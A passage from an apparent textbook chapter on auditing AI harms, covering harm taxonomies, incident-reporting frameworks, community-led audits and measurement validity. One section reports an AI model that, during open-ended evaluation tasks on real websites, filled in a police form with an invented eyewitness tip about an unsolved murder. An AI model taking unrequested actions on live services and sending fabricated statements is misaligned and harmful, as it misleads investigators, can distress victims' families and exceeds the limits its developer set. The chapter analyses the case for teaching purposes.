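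Allocative and representational harm are the terms auditors are most likely to meet elsewhere. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach brought them into machine learning research in 2017. A system causes allocative harm when it withholds information, opportunities or resources, as when a chatbot steers a student towards weaker universities because of her race. It causes representational harm when it reproduces beliefs about social groups that support an unjust hierarchy. A list of Ethiopian stews doesn't deprive anyone of money or a job, so if it is harmful, the harm is representational. An auditor who only compares selection rates will find allocative harms but miss representational ones.

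The chatbot's dinner suggestions also show that an auditor needs more than these labels to choose between two harms on the list. Suggesting Ethiopian stews to a woman because of her name is stereotyping. Suggesting Italian and Mexican food to everyone, as ChatGPT mostly did when Wang and colleagues tested it, looks more like erasure, which Shelby and colleagues describe as the systematic absence of things associated with a group.

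The definitions also have gaps. Shelby and colleagues describe allocative harm as something that happens to historically marginalised groups. A strict reading of this leaves out a screener that refuses 8% of eligible people at random, although those people lose just as much money as they would from a biased one. An auditor should count them, but she might not if she relied on this definition alone.

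### Building a list from research

Shelby and colleagues built their taxonomy in stages:

1. They searched a database of computing research for terms such as "algorithmic harm" and found 85 articles. Following citations and searching the output of other organisations produced 125 more sources. They dropped 38, which left 172.
2. Two researchers independently recorded how each source described harm, and stopped looking for new sources when these no longer produced new kinds.
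3. The team merged near-synonyms, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and grouped related harms together.
4. If one term dominated a group, judging by how often researchers cited it, that term became the group's name.
5. They repeated the grouping three times, with a reader who knew little about harm in mind.

The team condensed some categories much more than others. They reduced 14 kinds of representational harm to six, but 66 initial codes for interpersonal harm to four kinds and 68 for societal harm to five. The kinds of interpersonal and societal harm are therefore likely to cover more variety, and an entry such as "privacy violations" gives auditors only a starting point for working out what to test.

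A list made this way contains only what researchers have written about. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their sources were mostly in English and reflected Western perspectives, and that they left out a lot of work by community campaigners. They also worry that a list can limit its users' imagination, and they warn against treating theirs as final or using it alone to calculate a system's overall harm.

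### Building a list from incidents

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) starts from events recorded in the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of more than 1,500 incidents and issues involving AI and related technology. More than 25 volunteers met at least every two weeks and made decisions by rough consensus. They surveyed about 50 people connected with the repository, studied earlier taxonomies and human rights charters, and asked outside experts to comment on a draft.

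Then they tested the draft on themselves. Between February and April 2024, members classified 39 incidents over nine rounds, making more than 1,000 separate annotations, and compared the results. They measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when their agreement is no better than chance. If they disagree in 20% of comparisons and chance alone would produce 50% disagreement, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. When annotators disagreed, the group revised the definitions.

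The resulting list divides nine types of harm into 69 specific harms. The types are autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. Abercrombie and colleagues expect to keep revising the list, and they quote a United Nations advisory body that called compiling a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand".

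Testing a list on real cases is clearly better than only publishing it. But the annotators had helped write the definitions, and nobody outside the working group had tried the taxonomy yet. High agreement also shows only that a list is clear, since two annotators would always agree when using a list with one category, even though it would be useless.

### Deriving a list from ethical theories

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) is the most ambitious recent attempt to fix a list of harms in advance. It lists 66 harms in 11 categories. Five categories cover harm to things outside the individual, such as ecosystems, infrastructure and companies, and six cover harm to people. Users can add specific harms at the lowest level, but Khan and Prithula intend the categories to change little.

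They defend the categories by appealing to 11 ethical theories, including utilitarianism, rights-based ethics and the ethics of care. They reason that if a kind of harm is objectionable under every theory, including it is not arbitrary, and people with different moral outlooks can accept the list. For each theory, they rated concern about each category as direct, indirect, conditional or neutral, then averaged the ratings and ran a statistical test. They found what they call a strong consensus on nine categories and a moderate one on two.

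The statistics add very little. Judging by the averages, Khan and Prithula scored direct concern as 3, indirect as 2 and conditional as 1, and they tested whether each average differs from zero. They rated no theory as neutral about any category, so no score was below 1 and the test could hardly have failed. It is also unsurprising that injury, fraud and oppression are objectionable under ethical theories. Auditors need help with questions on which the theories conflict, such as whether a stereotype harms someone who enjoys it.

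In another, more informative test, they considered whether removing each category would leave some harms that nobody could describe without losing the moral point. It would in every case, which is evidence that no category is redundant but doesn't show that the list is complete. To test completeness, they checked that the taxonomy could accommodate the incidents in the AIAAIC Repository and the imagined harms in 16 major works of science fiction.

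The dish chatbot is still hard to place. "Algorithmic discrimination and bias against individual" comes under financial or occupational harm, but a stereotyped dinner suggestion is neither. It may belong under "societal and cultural erosion", but two annotators could easily disagree. Shelby and colleagues' list is shorter and has an obvious place for it.

### Lists for counting incidents

Governments and researchers who track AI harms across many systems need labels more than checklists. In 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, or CSET, published a framework for this purpose. An event counts as AI harm if it has four elements:

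- an entity, such as a person or organisation, that experienced
- a harm event or harm issue that
- someone can directly link to the behaviour of
- an AI system.

CSET then divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is observable, verifiable and definitive, such as an injury or a financial loss. Intangible harm can't be directly observed or has no material or physical effect, such as a violation of privacy. CSET points out that data on tangible harm are more consistent because tangible harm is easier to detect. An analyst who keeps only the most consistent data will therefore record many car crashes and few cases of stereotyping, and people can mistake this difference in evidence for a difference in importance.

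The framework also separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur, and lets users add categories. CSET made a version for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Two annotators classify each incident independently, colleagues review their work, and CSET randomly selects some incidents for a final check. Users who adapt the framework are supposed to document their definitions so that others can trace the differences.

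The OECD followed in 2024 with its definitions of an incident and a hazard. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, turned these into a form that anyone could use to report an event. They collected 88 possible questions from four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and an international portal for product recalls. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 to fill gaps. Seven of the 29 are mandatory, including the type of harm and its severity.

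The form offers seven types of harm: physical, psychological, reputational, economic or property, environmental, public interest or critical infrastructure, and human or fundamental rights. It also has a box for "other". The 2024 definition doesn't mention reputation, so someone could report a purely reputational harm on the form, but it wouldn't count as an incident unless it also violated a right or harmed a community. Perset and colleagues expect countries to apply the framework differently and think that studying the differences will show how people perceive incidents in different places.

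#### What has changed since

Most of these taxonomies predate the current generation of AI systems, but people still use parts of them. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* takes ten of its 13 categories from CSET and adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in every category, based on reports in the AI Incident Database. The tracker's makers say the model's ratings agree with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but they still advise treating the patterns as only indicative.

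The additions show that even the main headings of a list can need revising after a few years. The added harms were not necessarily new. Shelby and colleagues had already included emotional distress in 2023, and both the OECD form and Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy have a heading for psychological harm, so at least that addition corrects an omission. Revising a list is also different from negotiating it, since researchers can add a category without consulting anyone who has suffered the harm.

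Abercrombie and colleagues predicted that most future additions to their list would be specific harms rather than new types. They may be right, because their types are broad enough to cover almost any harm. But that breadth also makes the types less informative. An auditor who reads "societal and cultural harm" on a checklist still has to work out what to test.

The tracker rates incidents one at a time, so it doesn't capture harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers. Shelby and colleagues likewise note that societal harms need not come from any single incident. An auditor who plans her tests using incident data alone is likely to overlook such harms.

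The overlap among so many lists is weak evidence that they are complete, because the people who wrote them borrowed from one another. Shelby and colleagues took their kinds of representational harm from an earlier taxonomy for software that labels images. Perset and colleagues drew on the AI Incident Database, which uses CSET's categories, and Khan and Prithula checked their work against the same repository that Abercrombie and colleagues had used. If community campaigners have found a harm that researchers and journalists have not reported, all of these lists could miss it.

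### Whether auditors should share a list at all

In *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) object to the way researchers use taxonomies to predict the effects of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or speech). They doubt that researchers can learn much from any general taxonomy about how a system will affect people.

Berman and colleagues argue that harm depends on where and how people use a system. A model tested in isolation has no social setting, so auditors will concentrate on the harms that appear without one. Researchers have written separate taxonomies for language models, image generators and speech generators, which suggests that the technology is the main cause of harm and that developers should deal with it. Berman and colleagues invite readers to imagine taxonomies for different social contexts instead. A taxonomy for benefits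 offices might begin with late rent and lost documents, and apply equally to harms caused by software and by clerks.

They also think some harms are incommensurable, meaning they can't be compared on a common scale. Their example is Indigenous languages, in which language models often work worse. This is a quality-of-service harm, and one remedy is to collect more recordings and texts. But some Māori and Australian Aboriginal communities care more about controlling their cultural knowledge and passing it on to the next generation than about access to language technology. For them, the remedy could be worse than the problem. A developer with a list of harms would know to consider both harms, but Berman and colleagues say the decision requires leadership from the community.

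Their remaining objection is that whoever writes a standard list has the power to decide which complaints look legitimate, and that the list becomes harder to challenge as more people adopt it. They compare this to environmental assessments that use cost-benefit analysis and so express the value of a river or forest in money.

Berman and colleagues conclude that governance should come first. Affected communities should have lasting, representative bodies that can deliberate about AI systems and hold developers to account, and taxonomies should be one input to these bodies' decisions. They don't explain how to set up such bodies because they consider that beyond the scope of a short paper.

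The best reply is that without a shared list nobody can compare findings. This already happens. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database define harm differently and therefore produce inconsistent results. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show how much a definition can matter even within one collection:

| Sector | All incidents | Incidents that meet CSET's definition of AI harm |
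|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 |
| Transport and storage | 28 | 21 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |

Arts and entertainment has more incidents than transport in the first column but fewer in the second. Two regulators using different counts could therefore disagree about which sector needs more attention, even if they agreed about every event. Perset and colleagues add that countries should agree on a format before setting up reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be expensive.

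The reply is convincing about counting. An auditor can report 12 privacy violations and 30 cases of stereotyping without deciding how many cases of stereotyping equal one privacy violation. Berman and colleagues don't really deny this, since they accept taxonomies as inputs. Their argument about incommensurable harms applies when someone adds the categories together or trades one against another, and Shelby and colleagues also warn against a version of this.

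The objection about context is harder to answer. Two audits may find very different harms under the same heading, since "loss of opportunity" could mean a missed job advert or a refused kidney transplant. Shelby and colleagues partly address this by arranging harms at several levels of detail, so that a policymaker can discuss allocative harm in general while an engineer tests for something narrower. For the benefits screener, an auditor could take the top-level headings from a published list and write the specific harms with the claimants. Others could then compare her totals under each heading, but only if she also publishes the specific harms she counted.

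### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, an AI model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. The case is a useful test because the tip seems to have had very little effect, so whether it counts as harm depends heavily on how each definition is worded.

Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* that Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site that asks the public for information about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Claude filled in the site's form, claiming to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page and asking the police to get in touch.

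The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such events into four categories, one of which is a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

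#### Under the OECD definitions

An event is an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of the listed harms. The tip injured nobody, and the police have not described any disruption to their work. A false report to the police might break a law, but the definition covers only laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, and a ban on false reports mainly protects investigations. So the tip was probably not an incident.

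It was a hazard if it "could plausibly" have led to one. If the tip had reached a detective, it might have wasted time or drawn suspicion towards an innocent person who matched the description. The tip was vague, which makes this less likely, but it is still plausible, so "hazard" seems the right label.

That verdict assumes that the tip might have got through, but officials did not explain why it went to spam. The danger was small if the site reliably filters out messages like this one, and considerable if it caught this one by chance. As with counterfactual harm, the answer depends on which facts an auditor holds fixed when she imagines what could have happened.

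#### Under the CSET framework

Two of the four elements are clearly present, since Claude is an AI system and its behaviour led directly to the tip. The other two are an entity and a harm to that entity. CSET's definition of AI harm includes the "potential for harm", so an annotator could name the police department as the entity and record a harm that may occur. The OECD's hazard and CSET's potential harm therefore overlap, but CSET classes potential harm as "AI harm", whereas the OECD keeps hazards separate from incidents. A headline figure for "AI harms" might include the tip, but one for "AI incidents" would not.

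An annotator could also argue that some harm did occur. CSET's examples of harm include "detrimental content", and a made-up witness statement in a murder case arguably qualifies, even if only a spam filter processed it. This seems a stretch, because it is hard to name anyone who was worse off, but CSET uses two annotators because of cases like this.

#### Under the taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues

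Here harm means physical, psychological or other damage to third parties. Annotators call it actual if public sources explicitly state that it happened, and potential if the sources indicate or suggest that it is "reasonably likely to occur". The news coverage doesn't describe any damage, so the harm was not actual.

It is less clear whether the event was a potential harm. "Reasonably likely" is a stricter standard than "could plausibly", and the tip had been sitting in spam for months by the time anyone wrote about it. A strict annotator would conclude that the event was neither an actual nor a potential harm. A more lenient one might cite the police statement, which stressed that companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement, and record potential damage to government services, under the political and economic type.

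#### What the labels leave out

The same event is therefore a hazard in one framework and a potential harm in another, and it may not count at all in the third. People who agree on what Claude did can still disagree about the label, because "plausibly", "potential" and "reasonably likely" set different standards. A database that combined reports from all three sources would count similar events inconsistently, which supports the case for a shared definition.

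It also shows how much an annotator depends on which people the sources mention. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police, who spoke of "real victims, grieving families", but no relative of a victim. The police did not disclose which murder the tip concerned, so relatives of any victim on the site might have wondered whether a machine had invented a witness to their case, and been upset by the thought. If so, the tip indirectly caused psychological harm after it became news, and an annotator who works from press reports could not know. The annotator would have to ask the families, just as auditors have learned of some other harms only from users.

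Someone could also object to the tip without claiming that it harmed anyone. Sending the police false evidence about a murder may be a wrong, and the developer rather than the model would be responsible for it. None of the three frameworks has a separate label for wrongs, although the OECD's definition covers some as violations of rights.

Anthropic had tried to list dangerous actions in advance. Hutchinson reports that Anthropic's instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions. They did not rule out submitting forms. The ban on destructive submissions was presumably meant to cover anything the specific items missed, but recognizing that a short message in a web form could be destructive requires thinking about who will read it.

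## Involving affected people in the audit

An auditor can ask affected people what happened to them, as with the families in Philadelphia. An auditor can also give them a larger role, such as deciding what the audit looks for. The table lists four forms of involvement, starting with the one that gives people the least control over what counts as harm, and applies each to the invented benefits screener.

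| Form | What affected people decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting outputs | Which outputs seem harmful | An applicant complains that the system rejected her hostel's address |
| Testing suspicions together | Also what might explain the harm, and how to check | Applicants compare refusals and suspect that missing addresses are the cause |
| Choosing what to audit | Also which systems and harms matter most | Applicants ask for an audit of waiting times as well as refusals |
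| Running the audit | Also which methods to use and what to do with the results | A claimants' group designs the audit with a statistician and plans a legal challenge |

### Reporting harmful outputs

Users found harmful behaviour in software before researchers named the practice. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses its title as the term for the ways people detect, understand or question a system's harmful behaviour while using it in daily life. The paper collects 15 cases. In one, a programmer noticed that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends as gorillas. In another, small business owners investigated together whether the review site Yelp disadvantaged businesses that did not advertise with it. A full everyday audit has four phases, though many audits stop earlier: someone notices a problem, other people hear about it, they propose and test explanations,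 and the company fixes the problem.

Some of these harms are easy for experts to miss. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in software that writes captions for images. The team learned only after release that the software called mosques and synagogues "churches". In another case, Google Translate turned a Persian message of condolence into congratulations when the message concerned people from certain countries, such as Lebanon. To find that error, an auditor would have to know Persian and think to test messages of condolence.

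The 15 cases show that expert audits miss harms, but they don't show how often. Shen and colleagues began with prominent cases they already knew and searched news and social media for more, so the collection was less likely to include complaints that nobody noticed or that turned out to be mistaken.

#### Four audits on Twitter

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, compared four cases using 17,984 tweets:

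- Twitter's software cropped large photos to make previews. In September 2020 a PhD student posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and the preview favoured his own face.
- ImageNet Roulette was an art project that labelled people's photos using a well-known research dataset. Its creators wanted to expose the dataset's biases, and many of the labels were offensive.
- Portrait AI turned photos into paintings in an 18th-century European style, and often made people of colour look white.
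- Apple Card gave the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns.

The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets by hand according to what each contributed. They then trained a program, which was 88% accurate, to sort the rest.

| Case | People who tweeted | Share who tweeted more than once | Most common kind of tweet | What followed |
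|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter cropping | 10,160 | 6% | Emotional reactions (69%) | Twitter apologised and later removed the algorithm |
| ImageNet Roulette | 2,286 | 14% | Evidence (52%) | The dataset lost about 600,000 images |
| Portrait AI | 1,226 | 10% | Evidence (73%) | The developer added an apology to the app's description |
| Apple Card | 1,687 | 13% | Sharing news and information (85%) | A regulator investigated |

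Most people posted once, and in each case fewer than 6% of the tweets proposed an explanation or a test. The figure for evidence in the Portrait AI case is misleading because many people were just sharing their portraits.

A few users ran proper tests. Some uploaded tall images with Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other, and the preview seemed to favour McConnell in either order. Others suspected that contrast, a smile or glasses might explain this. One proposed darkening McConnell's face and lightening Obama's to see whether the result changed. Twitter had said it tested the software for bias before using it. Experts later followed up the users' findings by measuring how differently the algorithm treated racial and gender groups.

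In the Apple Card case, by contrast, New York's financial regulator found no illegal discrimination. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, said it did not consider gender. The regulator blamed poor management of the card's launch, although a journalist at TechCrunch argued that the regulator's methods fell short of modern auditing standards. The finding doesn't rule out harm, since a low limit can hurt a woman even if the bank broke no law. But the tweets couldn't prove discrimination either. Couples with very different limits had more reason to post than couples with similar limits, so even thousands of testimonies would not show whether women did worse on average.

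Attention also depended on who was posting. Li and colleagues listed the ten people in each case who posted most and the ten whose tweets got the most likes and retweets. Across the cases, 34 of the people with the most likes and retweets had more than 1,000 followers, compared with 23 of those who posted most. Portrait AI attracted no celebrities and little press, and users were still reporting the same problem more than a year later. Four cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the number of complaints is a poor measure of how serious a harm is.

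### Testing suspicions together

*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website built to make this kind of testing more systematic. The researchers first watched 11 people look for harmful images from an AI image generator. The participants often sensed that something was wrong but struggled to say what. The researchers also gave them Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy of harms, with examples. Two people mostly tried variations on the first few examples, and another worried that the categories would stifle people's creativity. Shelby and colleagues had warned that a list could have this effect.

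The finished site replaced the taxonomy with 50 worked examples. Users can compare the images from two requests side by side and see which topics other people have neglected. To report a harm, they explain what they noticed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like if someone fixed the problem. Other users can then discuss the report.

Deng and colleagues tested the site with 45 students at a US university. The students spent 40 minutes auditing the image generator Stable Diffusion and could continue the discussion online for three weeks. They submitted 164 reports. The researchers then asked 84 paid online workers whether they could understand why each reporter found the images harmful, and showed the results to 10 people who evaluate AI systems in industry.

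Comparison was especially useful, and about 74% of the reports involved comparisons between requests. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the much higher-quality images of "Indian people". People may therefore be unable to report a harm until they see what others get, which is hard if they only use their own accounts.

The students' reports were far from complete. Of the 205 labels they used for affected groups, 69% were for race or gender, and about 80% of their labels for types of harm were for stereotyping or erasing social groups. Students who looked at more examples reported more harms per request, but many of these were close variations on the examples. The study had no comparison group working without the site, so it doesn't show how much the site helped.

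On average, 80% of the online workers could understand why the reporter saw a harm. But in a few cases, everyone on the research team understood the report and most of the workers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from students from groups with few members among the workers, 55 of whom identified as White. They did not confirm this, but the possibility is a good reason for an auditor to read reports that few people understand before discarding them.

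#### Help from AI agents

Since then, researchers have added AI agents to the process. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people test a shopping chatbot with and without agents that suggested tests, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With the agents, the average success rate of attempts to make the chatbot fail rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individuals tried a wider range of approaches.

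But people often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with few changes. An audit could therefore involve dozens of affected people and still mostly record a language model's assessment of what is harmful. Asking people for their own assessment before showing them the agent's would probably reduce this problem, though it would make the audit somewhat slower.

### Choosing what to audit

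In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, teachers in Hawai'i helped decide what an audit should look for. The researchers held four one-hour workshops in March 2025 with 22 teachers from two public primary schools on O'ahu. Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many of the teachers already used chatbots to plan lessons. At the workshops, the teachers discussed AI outputs and their own concerns, then designed tools for finding harmful outputs.

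Several of the outputs would look harmless to most outsiders:

- A maths puzzle for children in Honolulu was about picking pineapples. Most participants found this offensive because of the role of pineapple plantations in Hawai'i's colonisation. They would have preferred something from their pupils' lives, such as taro.
- A history answer said that Hawaiians initially welcomed Captain James Cook and that his visit "ended tragically" with his death. It left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians.
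- An image misrepresented the *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth. Participants in one workshop had never heard of the object. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another said that many new teachers from the mainland would use the image "without thinking twice".

The researchers had chosen these outputs after two rounds of feedback from educators in Hawai'i, so they already expected some of the objections. The problems teachers raised from their own experience are better evidence that local people find harms others miss. One teacher had noticed ChatGPT confusing two traditional stories about the figure Maui. Another said images of Hawai'i always contained people in hula skirts, even when the request did not mention them.

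The teachers also changed the standard for judging accuracy. Traditional stories and proverbs can have several legitimate versions, so some teachers wanted to know who had written a source and who had taught that person. An ordinary fact-checking tool would check claims against a single correct version, which may not exist. The researchers had planned to build a general-purpose tool for educators in Hawai'i, but concluded that this would not serve the community. This is a strong example of people negotiating what counts as an error, as well as adding errors to a list. But once people agree to require that a source's teachers be traced, an auditor could apply that requirement to every chatbot in the same way.

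#### How people without training set priorities

It is less clear how well people judge systems they have no special knowledge of. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, asked 110 people to assess government uses of AI, such as allocating public housing and detecting immigration fraud. Each person judged up to three of 13 scenarios. Participants first watched a short video about bias and read sample answers from Eric, a fictional social worker. They then rated the risk of a mistake, named the groups it might harm and said which groups designers should prioritise.

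Jackson and colleagues report four main findings:

1. People apply consistent values but adapt their judgements to the situation.
2. They rate systems as riskier when researchers consider the possible harm more severe.
3. The groups they think a system might harm are not always the ones they would prioritise when designing it.
4. They think about what a system ought to do, and don't only look for errors.

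There is good evidence that people adapt their risk ratings to the system they are judging. Participants gave immigration fraud detection an average risk of 4.33 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for a system that optimises renewable energy production. Their ratings followed the researchers' own severity ratings less closely, rising by only 0.14 for each extra point on the researchers' five-point scale. At that rate, participants' ratings of the most and least severe systems would differ by about half a point.

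The evidence for consistent values is also limited. About 37% of the variation in risk ratings came from stable differences between people, but their answers to a questionnaire about personal values did not predict the ratings. Perhaps some people worry more than others. Although 90% agreed that AI should consider people's needs and wellbeing, 49.5% also agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider needs or wellbeing.

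Participants tended to mention veterans as possible victims more often than they prioritised them, and did the opposite with people of low socioeconomic status. These differences are small enough that chance could explain them. Some difference is also reasonable, since a group can be at risk without being the one that most needs protection.

In 81.5% of responses, people named at least one group that the researchers expected the system to harm, but on average they named only about half of the expected groups. They usually noticed risks related to race, but identified parental status in only 29% of the cases where the researchers thought it mattered. Auditors of the benefits screener who relied on such a panel might check for racial bias but not for whether single parents had trouble with the form.

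The researchers' list is not a perfect standard either. Participants sometimes mentioned groups, such as gender minorities, that the researchers had not linked to any of the scenarios. Jackson and colleagues treat these as false positives, but some might be real risks they overlooked. The participants were also online volunteers judging alone, so the study provides little evidence of how people would assess a system that decides their own housing, or what they would conclude after a discussion.

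### Running the audit

The Eticas Foundation, which audits AI systems with civil society groups, gives affected people a role from start to finish. Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, in *Community-led AI Audits*, divide the work into nine steps:

1. Choose a system by listening to people's experiences of it.
2. Study how the system works, where people use it and what harm it might do.
3. Identify everyone involved, including those it affects indirectly.
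4. Check what information the auditors can legally obtain.
5. Build alliances with communities and civil society organisations.
6. Agree on the questions, methods and timetable.
7. Collect data, with people's consent.
8. Analyse the data together, explaining the technical parts.
9. Recommend changes that the community can demand from developers and policymakers.

They recommend planning a campaign or lawsuit from the outset, so that the audit produces the evidence it will need.

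How much community members do in an audit depends on the method. They may follow scripts to test a system, or donate records of how it treated them. In the European Union, they can use their legal right to obtain their personal data from a company, then pass it to the auditors. When auditors collect data automatically from a website or read a system's code, community members mostly advise and observe, though they may still have chosen the questions.

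#### An audit of a prison algorithm

One completed audit, from 2024, examined RisCanvi, a system that estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Almost no data about its use were public. Eticas worked with Iridia, a prisoners' rights organisation, which identified people to talk to, built trust with them and conducted interviews. The team interviewed prisoners, prison staff, a person who validated the system's results, and other professionals and campaigners. It also tested the system's predictions statistically using substitute data.

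Prisoners knew the least about the system's existence. Staff who supplied information to it did not know how it worked and did not feel able to contradict its estimates. An auditor who only compared predictions with later arrests would have learned none of this. The prisoners' lack of knowledge matters even when an estimate is accurate, because a prisoner who doesn't know that the system exists can't challenge its estimate of him. On some views, this wrongs him whether or not the estimate harms him.

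The same finding shows a limit of community-led auditing. Prisoners who had never heard of RisCanvi could not have asked for an audit of it, so someone else had to ask on their behalf. The prisoners described their experiences in interviews, while Iridia helped design the method.

Organisations like Iridia also bring trust that auditors lack. In 2023, Eticas audited Azul, a system that scanned customers' faces to estimate a price for life insurance, and needed people with Down syndrome to donate data. Cedown Jerez, which had supported people with Down syndrome for years, recruited the participants.

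### Who speaks for the affected people

An organisation may not represent all the concerns of the people it speaks for. A prisoners' rights group may be more interested in wrongful detention than in dull problems such as slow paperwork, even if prisoners care about both. In Hawai'i, the teachers could not agree on who should govern an auditing tool. Some preferred state education officials, others wanted to keep the government out, and others wanted each school to decide. The workshops did not include cultural practitioners or the pupils who would learn the wrong history.

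People within a community also disagree about harm. Some of the teachers did not think the pineapple puzzle was biased, so an auditor who had met only them might have approved it. *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (Rakova and Dobbe, 2023) mentions research on forest management in Nepal, where local people's knowledge of the forest differed with gender, literacy and caste. An auditor there who spoke only to literate men might report their view as the whole village's.

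Inviting only users to take part in an audit can exclude the people most at risk. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues point out that personnel officers use CV-screening tools, but the people the tools may harm are applicants. An officer might find a tool excellent even if it harms applicants. Rakova and Dobbe extend the point to environmental damage, such as water pollution from cloud computing, which can affect people who have never used the service.

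Even people who take part may have little influence. The students in the *WeAudit* study could call any image harmful, but the site was designed to send their reports to AI companies, whose staff would choose which ones mattered. Some industry practitioners said they would prioritize reports that surprised other users, and one said such an image could attract media attention. Deng and colleagues worry that this serves the company more than the people affected. It also gives lower priority to harms that people have come to expect, since a familiar stereotype may surprise nobody.

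#### Replies to these problems

*Whose Knowledge Counts?* proposes giving participants different levels of responsibility. Newcomers could flag suspicious outputs, and people with more cultural knowledge could review them. This makes sense for the bamboo stamp, because someone who has never seen one can't tell whether a picture of it is accurate. But someone still has to decide who counts as an expert, and the teachers disagreed about who should have that kind of authority. The most knowledgeable people could also end up doing most of the work.

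Another proposal is to record disagreements and the reasons for them instead of treating them as mistakes. An auditor could report that most teachers objected to the pineapple puzzle because of the plantations, while a few saw no bias. This is more useful than a verdict alone, especially to a teacher who doesn't know the history. The school must still decide whether to use the puzzle.

The Hawaiian project also suggests that a community should be free to reject AI altogether. Teachers can reject it without waiting for a developer to fix anything, but prisoners can't refuse a RisCanvi assessment, so they need outside help. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues therefore recommend working out who has power over whom before the audit begins, and Rakova and Dobbe want affected people to have meaningful access to redress.

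Jackson and colleagues, by contrast, found that gender, age, income, education and minority status did not predict how risky people thought a system was. They conclude that organisers should focus less on matching the population's demographics and more on helping people discuss how shared principles apply to a particular system. That may be reasonable for judging the overall risk of a housing algorithm, which most people can understand from a description. It would not work for the bamboo stamp, because an auditor needs people who know the object, and a demographically balanced panel might include none.

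An auditor should therefore choose participants partly for what they can know. For the benefits screener, they should include people who have tried to apply without a fixed address, whom she could probably reach through a hostel or an advice charity. They should also include people who gave up before finishing the form. The system never refused these people, so the 8% of eligible applicants in the office's figures doesn't include them, and the auditor may not learn that they exist unless she asks.

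## Scoring harm when people disagree

Suppose the auditor of the dish chatbot finds suitable people, shows them a sample of its answers and reports that 14% were harmful. That number depends on what she meant by "harmful", what she told people to look for, who they were and how she combined their judgments when they disagreed.

### From an idea to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social-science measurement. Social scientists have spent decades measuring things that people define differently, such as democracy and ideology. They separate four stages, which Wallach and colleagues illustrate with text that demeans social groups:

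1. The background concept covers everything people might mean by demeaning text.
2. Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition. They might choose women, people over 40 and disabled people, then list signs of demeaning text, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Each sign gives them an indicator, which is something they can count.
3. They build an instrument for counting, which means choosing raters, writing guidelines with examples and deciding how to combine the results.
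4. They apply the instrument to a sample of outputs.

AI researchers often don't explicitly define the harm they are measuring. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes, relied on broad definitions, so the online workers who helped create them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Some disagreement between raters therefore comes from the researchers' unclear definitions.

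Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose the auditor counts the Ethiopian dishes that the chatbot suggests to people with Ethiopian names, and calls the total "stereotyping". The total will also rise when those people ask for Ethiopian recipes, so it partly measures helpfulness. Social scientists would say the score lacks discriminant validity, because it doesn't separate stereotyping from helpfulness. It also lacks content validity, because it leaves out part of the concept. For example, it would miss an answer that suggests lasagne and explains what pasta is.

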